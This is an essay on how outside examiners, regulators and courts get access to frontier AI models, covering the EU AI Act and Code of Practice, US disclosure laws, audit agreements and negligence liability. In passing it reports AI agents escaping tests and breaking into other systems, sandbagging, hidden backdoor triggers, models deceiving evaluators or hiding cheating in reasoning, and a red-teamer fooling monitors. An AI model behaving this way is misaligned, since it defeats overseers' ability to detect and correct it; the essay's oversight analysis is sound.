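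Training records help examiners trace a fault to its cause. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found child abuse material that earlier checks had missed. Internal test results also let examiners concentrate on what the developer didn't test. But records can't replace access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden trigger for bad behaviour can be very hard to find from outputs, even for someone who has the full training data.

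Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the examiner was able to do, because a label such as "grey-box" could mean several things.

### Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk can follow to comply with the AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

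Appendix 3.4 covers everyone who evaluates a model under the Code, including the developer's own staff. These evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, chains of thought and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities). They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, past test results, and enough computing power and engineering help.

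The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. Four people could do 640 hours of work in that time. The UK AI Security Institute's blue team had only 160 hours, the equivalent of one week's work for four people, for the unsuccessful first phase of its sandbagging game.

The developer first decides what is "appropriate", and it may take security into account. Charnock and colleagues try to define the word more precisely using three standards from the Code. They equate "best practice" with access to outputs, reasoning and model versions without safeguards, and "the state of the art" with all of those plus token probabilities and fine-tuning. They class white-box access as "more innovative" because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

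Their reading is awkward because developers could keep white-box access from becoming standard by never providing it. An examiner has a stronger argument for fine-tuning, because Appendix 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators and names fine-tuning as an example. Fine-tuning also worked best in the sandbagging game.

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that materially increases the risk. The reference model may never have had an outside evaluation, because a model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter can qualify if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable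 grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The second exception applies when a developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could exploit this exception by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept, so it should publish the terms it offered and the reasons candidates gave for declining.

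The appendix also forbids developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without her permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass her tests. The Commission has a separate legal power to demand access.

### Theft, trade secrets and paid auditors

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so developers have good reason not to share them. More limited access can also leak information. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities. Casper and colleagues say that a small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, but that an examiner might be able to reconstruct weights from certain combinations of weights and activations. Developers therefore have to consider what each type of output reveals, as well as protect the weights themselves.

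Evaluators who work for several developers might also pass know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a bigger risk, because developers regularly hire each other's staff. Confidentiality agreements already bind those employees and could bind examiners too, although a developer has less influence over someone whose career doesn't depend on that developer.

In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. Such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards. These incidents justify stricter containment, but they don't show that outsiders are especially careless, because agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests the month before.

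The most serious objection to current audits is that developers choose the auditors and often pay them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence, and an AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each.

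Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. An auditor's income would then depend less on pleasing any one company. But if the Forum also chose the auditors, developers would still be selecting their own auditors, so someone else should award the contracts.

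### Examining a model without taking it away

The most mature solution is for the examiner to work on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An examiner of AI systems could similarly use the developer's computers and take away only agreed results. But she can't easily tell whether the developer is recording her tests.

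An outside examiner could also work remotely through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. In one proposed version, she gets full access to a mock model and mock data, writes her tests there, and submits them to run on the real model. Designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit is still a research problem.

A secure enclave lets an outside examiner test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. It is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The examiner and developer first agree on a program, and the enclave produces a signed record of the program it is running. Both check this record before the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the examiner sends in the encrypted tests. The enclave releases only the agreed result.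 The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves also require all parties to be online at once.

Cryptographic proof could show that a test result came from a particular model. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights *W*, calculated with a function *H* for which nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint:

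*c* = *H*(*W*)

For each test input *x*, it then returns an output *y* and a proof that

*y* = *f*(*x*, *W*) and *H*(*W*) = *c*

The examiner can check this "zero-knowledge" proof without seeing the weights. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would also have to prove that some of the answers it gives them came from the model with the same fingerprint, *c*. Otherwise it could submit one model for testing and sell another. The fingerprint would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and tools, because a company can change how a product behaves without changing the weights.

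These proofs still need too much computation for routine use on large models. For the near term, Brundage and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation, in which auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model in use. This should reveal if a developer has substituted a different model, but it might miss a small change.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

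Outside evaluators have gained much more access to reasoning and confidential documents than to activations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. They report that in 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic did give the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of known weaknesses.

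For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for this. OpenAI also reviewed a 2025 METR report before publication. According to Sato, a METR employee, the report's redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and did not affect the conclusions.

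Anthropic has let METR compare what it tells the public with what it leaves out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues consider this review one of the first frontier AI audits. In March, METR (2026) published a similar review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, including comments on the redactions.

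Such reviews can go against the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. But *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the published report.

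The broadest exercise so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's list of what the companies provided doesn't include activations or gradients. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

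The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could redact confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected such decisions. An auditor can therefore depend on a company for access even if the company doesn't fund it.

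METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) illustrates the value of confidential information. METR concluded from the companies' descriptions of their architectures that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down. Tests of outputs could not have established this, and it may not be true of later models. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled some of the company's monitors.

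### Grades of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found. They say the costs are very uncertain, and the expected dates are from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access to the model | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs, reasoning and token scores, with filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
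| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box, plus samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights, training data and hardware, checked by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff, which can expose carelessness but probably not a secret model. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined cheating, for instance if the United States and China had to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

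The scale grades the whole audit, so white-box access comes only with years of oversight of the whole company. Examiners don't need to wait that long, because a team can run probes on one model within weeks, as the sandbagging game showed. Charnock and colleagues also accept that a company may give deeper access in one respect than in others. A developer could add activations and gradients to an AAL-2 audit, as long as the report didn't present the result as AAL-3.

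### A sample access agreement

An agreement for examining a frontier model before release could start from the Code's provisions and correct the weaknesses METR found in its own pilot. Developers would probably object most to the terms on publication, although four of them have already given up the right to approve a report. The time limits here are illustrative, except for the 20 business days.

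1. **Independence.** The examiner owns no shares in the developer and publishes any other ties to it. A fund that the developer does not control chooses her and pays a fixed fee, whatever she finds.
2. **Models.** The developer supplies the version it intends to release, with the same prompts, filters and tools, and a version without safeguards. It also tells her about any more capable model in internal use.
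3. **Access.** The examiner can use outputs, token probabilities, full reasoning text, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The weights stay on the developer's machines.
4. **Records.** She can search the training data, read internal test results, including those of earlier versions that failed, and interview staff.
5. **Time.** She has at least 20 business days, starting when all the access works. If the developer changes the model, she gets extra time to repeat the affected tests.
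6. **Methods.** She chooses the tests and can widen their scope. The developer does not store or analyse them without her permission, and she can inspect its system logs to check.
7. **Security.** Her team passes background checks and works on site or through a monitored interface. Both sides approve the containment for dangerous tests, and either can stop a test that breaches it.
8. **Refusals.** The developer gives written reasons for refusing any request. A mediator whom both sides chose in advance rules within two business days, and the examiner publishes a list of the requests that the developer still refuses.
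9. **Publication.** The developer sees the report a week early. It can correct facts and request redactions to protect security, privacy or trade secrets, but it cannot change the conclusions or delay the report. The examiner marks every redaction and states whether it affects her conclusions. If the developer withdraws, she announces it.
10. **Contents.** The report lists the access she had, the tests she ran and their estimated miss rates. It also gives the justifications, assumptions and limitations that the template in *Audit Cards* (2025) calls for.
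11. **Expiry.** The findings apply only to the version and settings she examined. The developer tells her about later changes and keeps a working copy for three years, so that another examiner can repeat the tests.

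## What statutes and regulators require

Unlike access agreements, laws bind developers whether or not they consent. None of the main laws on AI in the European Union or the United States contains a general duty to build systems whose internals people can examine, though some provisions come close. Credit and data protection law focuses on the person a system has refused and reaches the model indirectly, while the EU's rules for the most capable models apply directly to the developer.

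### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused loan applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just tell her that she missed the qualifying score or that it followed its internal policies. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

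The commentary also describes how a lender with a scoring system can find the reasons. It compares the applicant's points for each factor, *s*ᵢ, with the average in a comparison group, *m*ᵢ, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls:

*d*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ

The comparison group can be the people who only just passed or everyone who applied. This choice can change the answer. Take the applicant who scored −2, and suppose the two groups had these averages:

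| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Debt ratio | −4 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 1 |
| Missed payment | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The main reason for her denial is the missed payment under the first comparison and her income under the second. Both are true, since she would have got the loan without the missed payment, or with another $2,000 a month and the same debt ratio. A lender that uses three factors can list them all, but with 300 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison group may decide what she is told to fix.

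A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. SHAP gives the same result as the comparison with all applicants for a simple scoring rule like this one, but for a network it gives an estimate that a developer can manipulate. A notice in the proper form can therefore list four specific reasons that had little to do with the refusal. That would violate the regulation, but neither the applicant nor her lawyer could tell from the notice.

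The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that they could not just tick the nearest item on a sample form. An agency can easily withdraw guidance like this, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the lender's duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. In effect, a lender may not use a model to refuse people if it can't find out what led to each refusal. This requirement comes closer than any other US rule to requiring examinable systems, although it binds the lender and affects the developer only through what lenders are willing to buy.

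Bank supervisors also issue guidance on the risks of using models. The 2011 version, SR 11-7, called for competent people who had not built a model to challenge it, and for banks to get evidence from outside suppliers of how they had designed their products. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new guidance still covers a bank's conventional scoring model, but not a language model that reads applicants' payslips.

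Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to see their personal data, also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The European Court of Justice interpreted these words in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data.

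The court ruled that a company cannot explain a result by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither would be intelligible. It suggested that the company might instead explain how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Lazar proposed much the same arrangement for secret algorithms.

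The words "actually applied" matter most for examinability because a simpler stand-in for the model may not describe the procedure applied to a particular applicant. The company needs some way to check its explanation against the real model if it is to defend that explanation before an authority. But the right applies to the company that controls the personal data, so a developer that sold the model and never handled the applicant's file owes the applicant nothing under Article 15. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the court extended the rules on automated decisions to a firm that only supplied a score, where the lender relied heavily on it.

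### Europe's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers, which it calls providers. Under Article 13, a developer must design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". High-risk systems include most that assess people's creditworthiness. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output.

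Article 13 probably doesn't require readable models. The duty concerns outputs, and it requires only enough transparency for the deployer to use the system properly. A strict reader could argue otherwise, because the article governs how developers design systems as well as what they write about them. But a developer could probably comply with an opaque network, a clear manual and a tool that estimates which factors influenced an output. If the tool's estimates are wrong, the deployer will misinterpret the output, so Article 13 arguably requires the developer to test them. It doesn't require the developer to look for a readable model first, as Rudin would.

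Other articles protect the evidence an examiner would need. High-risk systems must log events automatically. Developers must document the system's general logic and main design choices, and keep these documents for ten years. These requirements come close to the weakest version of the duty, which is to avoid needlessly destroying examinability, and they would be a small burden for a careful developer.

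Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if a deployer based the decision on the system's output and it has legal or similarly serious effects on her that she considers harmful. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even if a human made the final decision. She can claim only against the deployer, though, and only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The deployer may also have to say very little about the system's "role". A bank could truthfully reply that the system produced a score and that a member of staff gave it considerable weight.

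These provisions don't yet help a loan applicant. Legislators have postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to release opaque systems early and avoid changing them significantly. Supporters of the delay can argue that the technical standards weren't ready and that developers would have had to guess what "transparent enough" meant. The delay will have been worthwhile only if the finished standards specify how often an explanation may be wrong.

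### The power to open a general-purpose model

The EU's timetable for its rules on general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

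Source code reveals little about how a trained network works, and the article doesn't mention weights or activations. The Commission filled this gap in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, access can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Examiners could use the last of these to record activations, remove a direction from them and see whether the output changes. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access.

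Under the regulation, the Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what outside examiners are testing, which examiners have not been able to secure by agreement. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but it could count against many of the people with the most experience of frontier models, because they gained it by working with developers.

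Even this power does not require developers to build examinable models. A developer complies by giving access to the model it has, however hard that model is to understand. The regulation forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a lawyer might argue that unreadable reasoning is such a constraint. But the rule concerns limits on access, such as a slow interface, and a court would have to read it very broadly to cover the model's architecture.

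Under Article 101, a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn. In urgent cases, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

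### What the Commission has done so far

In describing its powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Its AI Office still moved to formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the news outlet Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

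In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents, which had escaped from tests over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. It later sent more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that these covered changes to the companies' safety practices and the evidence that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator with the power to fine has therefore asked developers in writing about the readability of their models.

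There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The investigations may show how early in development the Act applies. Legal experts doubt that it covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The scope of the exemption matters for examinability because a developer chooses its architecture and training method, and decides what records to keep, long before release. If the exemption is broad, the Commission can question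 those choices only once they are hard to reverse.

Capacity may limit the Commission more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. Christoph also cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories argue that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

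### Explainability in the Code of Practice

Most leading developers have agreed to comply with the Act through the voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is more specific about internals than the Act is. Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk, alongside weak security and a model's access to tools. Developers that sign the code must consider this list when they identify a new model's risks.

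Under the code, opacity can therefore make a model dangerous, but it isn't forbidden. A developer may not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and it must allow a safety margin for what it doesn't know, so opacity could in principle prevent it from proceeding. But the developer decides how much weight to give its own ignorance. If it has never measured how often its examiners miss hidden objectives, it has no miss rate that would require it to stop.

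Under Measure 7.5, a developer sends the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it. The report includes any information the office needs to understand material changes in the risks, such as whether the model's chain of thought has become "less legible by humans". The office may let a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still provide this information in an interim report without delay. The office should therefore learn about a loss of readable reasoning at about the time customers get the model.

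The public may not learn of a decline in legibility, because developers publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to manage the risks. The clause also sets no limit on the decline and provides no way to measure it. A developer could comply by describing its model's reasoning as "somewhat less legible". The office would learn far more if the developer reported the share of staged violations that a monitor caught in the old model and in the new one.

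Two less prominent provisions may be more useful to an examiner. Developers must keep a detailed description of each model's architecture for at least ten years after release and provide it if the office asks. The office could use this description to establish whether GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which outsiders have had to infer from news reports. The code also suggests filtering out training data that might produce "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". It offers this only as an example of a possible safeguard, but the example shows that the drafters thought developers could influence whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

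The code also covers evaluators' access, including access to activations where appropriate. A developer that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, still has to comply with the Act by other means, and Christoph expects the Commission to send it more requests for information.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

No U.S. federal statute gives a regulator a power like the one in Article 92, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

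SB 53 addresses model internals only indirectly. It treats weights as something to protect from theft and gives no outsider a right to examine them. It requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But developers have to report only the deception they discover. A developer that can't read its models' reasoning will discover less, so the law may give developers an incentive not to examine their models.

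New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final version is close to California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. Like California's law, it relies on published safety plans and doesn't require developers to open their models to examination. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei groups with the other two as transparency legislation. The penalties are much smaller than Europe's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, while the EU can fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

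Federal policy has so far depended on promises. Leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

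The auditors may therefore start work a month before anyone has settled what controls they should expect to find. The larger uncertainty is what they will be allowed to see. A company can keep a promise to hire an auditor by hiring one who only reads policies and interviews staff, which costs far less than hiring one who can run probes on the model. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company that gives its auditor too little access breaks no law. If the January standards specify access to internals, the accord could still achieve something that the state laws have not, because all six companies would have accepted the same terms and none would be at a disadvantage to the others.

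### Method, result or disclosure

Legislators who want to go further can require developers to use a particular method, achieve a particular result, or disclose what they did and found.

A rule that requires a specific method is the easiest kind to check, since an inspector only has to see whether the developer used that method, but it is also the easiest kind to get wrong. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required every frontier developer to examine its models with sparse autoencoders, then the most promising tool. Sparse autoencoders have produced disappointing results since then, but developers would still have to run them and pay staff to write up the findings.

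A rule that requires a result leaves developers free to choose better methods, but it works only if someone can measure the result. A regulator can set a maximum rate of false explanations for credit decisions and check it by rerunning the model. It can't yet set a similar limit for hidden objectives in an AI agent, because nobody knows how many real ones auditors miss. If a statute required developers to "reliably detect" such objectives anyway, they would have an incentive to choose tests in which the flaws are easy to find.

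Requiring certain results could make matters worse. If the law punished developers whenever a model's reasoning looked suspicious or hard to follow, their easiest response would be to train the reasoning to look better. In OpenAI's experiment, that kind of training hid the cheating without stopping it. Legislators should therefore never set targets for how the reasoning looks. It is safer to measure how often monitors catch staged violations, provided that developers don't train on the same tests.

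Amodei long favoured disclosure rules because they require the least knowledge from legislators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then risked creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the main sources of risk. He thought developers should first disclose their tests and incidents, so that legislators could use this evidence to write better laws.

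He now thinks that stage is over, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI models could threaten critical infrastructure and the financial system. He proposes regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism.

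His argument supports compulsory testing better than it supports compulsory interpretability. He originally opposed a law requiring developers to scan their models because there was too little evidence that examiners could reliably find problems inside them. That evidence improved much less between 2024 and 2026 than the evidence of danger did. The main elements of his proposal include nothing about examining activations or reasoning, and they cover weights only as something to keep secure. The details deserve scrutiny because his company, Anthropic, would be among those tested, and large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones. However, the proposal would also let the government stop Anthropic from selling its models.

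The comparison with aircraft supports more access than Amodei asks for. To certify a new design, a manufacturer gives the FAA its drawings, calculations and test results, and also flies the aircraft. Testing AI models only through their outputs would be like certifying aircraft only by watching them fly. A model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. A testing law would be much stronger if it gave testers the access that the Commission's regulation lists, including the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state.

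The argument against requiring explanations too early is that legislators would get hollow ones. Credit law partly supports this argument, since after decades of mandatory reasons, lenders had standard forms they could tick without describing the real reason. Explanations become hollow in this way when nobody checks them against the model. But the same history also counts against waiting, because the legal duty to give accurate reasons gave the bureau a basis for objecting to those forms and gave lenders a lasting reason to prefer models they could explain.

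Waiting also carries a risk, which Amodei describes in general terms as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. By the time researchers know which internals matter most, developers may have built their products around models that no longer reason in words. Some requirements avoid this dilemma because they don't depend on any method of interpretation. A law can require developers to keep training records and working copies of their models, give notice before they adopt an architecture that hides more of the reasoning, and let a qualified examiner inspect the model. If interpretation methods improve, examiners can then apply them to the models and records that developers have kept.

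Legislators could then let the regulator add requirements as the evidence improves. A method might become compulsory once independent trials had shown that it finds flaws other methods miss, with an acceptable rate of false alarms. The requirement could lapse after two years unless new trials confirmed the result on current models. Linear probes for monitoring agents might qualify fairly soon. Developers would object that they couldn't predict what the law would require next year. But they would have an incentive to take part in the trials, because a developer that refused would have no influence over which methods became compulsory, while its competitors' results would.

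## Liability and evidence in court

Fines under the EU's AI Act don't compensate people harmed by a developer's model, so those people have to sue. Lawsuits can also push developers to make their systems examinable. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for faults first, and a judge can order it to produce evidence that no regulator has requested. Both effects depend on how much the injured person can prove about a system that its own developer may not understand.

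### Proving negligence

A claimant alleging negligence must show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, filed three more in San Francisco in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on various grounds that same week.

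In such cases the damage is clear, and opacity mainly makes it harder to prove breach and causation. A transcript shows what the model wrote, but not why, whether the company could have found the tendency before release, or whether a different safeguard would have prevented the death.

To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a court compares the developer's conduct with the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable developer would have done. Common practice doesn't settle what is reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors don't examine their models either.

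Developers can also try to shift the blame to whoever was using the system. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how companies put a person "in the loop" to supervise an AI system and then rely on her presence to avoid liability, although she can't know all the ways it might malfunction. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have stepped in when its Autopilot system failed. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane) reports that the jury found this unconvincing. The jury still assigned the driver two thirds of the responsibility, so the argument reduced Tesla's share.

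### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for deciding whether someone should have taken a precaution. Leaving it out is negligent if its cost, *B*, is less than the expected harm it would avert:

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

Here *L* is the size of the loss, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are its probabilities without and with the precaution. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and examining its internals would cost $20 million. If the examination cuts the chance to 0.7%, it reduces the expected loss by 0.3% of $10 billion, or $30 million, and the developer is negligent if it skips the examination. If the examination cuts the chance only to 0.9%, it reduces the expected loss by $10 million, and the developer may skip it.

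Liability therefore depends on how well someone can show that the examination works. If the developer fixes every flaw it finds, an examination that catches a share *d* of dangerous flaws averts *d* × $100 million in losses, so a $20 million examination must catch more than 20% of them to be worth its cost. If the examiner also wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and each false alarm costs $100 million in delay, the expected cost rises by about $5 million and the threshold rises to 25%. Only flaws that cheaper tests would have missed count towards the losses averted. Auditing games measure detection rates for planted flaws, but a defence lawyer can fairly object that nobody knows the rate for real ones or the basis for the 1% figure.

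Even a claimant who wins this argument may lose on causation. In most civil cases, she must show that the examination would more likely than not have prevented her injury. An examination that catches 30% of flaws is worth its cost in this example, so omitting it is a breach, but it would probably have missed the flaw that hurt her. The developer could therefore be negligent without being liable to anyone. Some US states let patients recover part of their damages when a doctor's mistake reduced their chance of survival, but courts have seldom extended this rule beyond medicine.

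A working copy of the model can resolve the problem, because the claimant's expert can run the omitted examination on it. If the examination finds the flaw, the 30% average no longer matters, since the result shows that the examination would have worked in this case. If the developer has deleted the model, the claimant has only the average to rely on.

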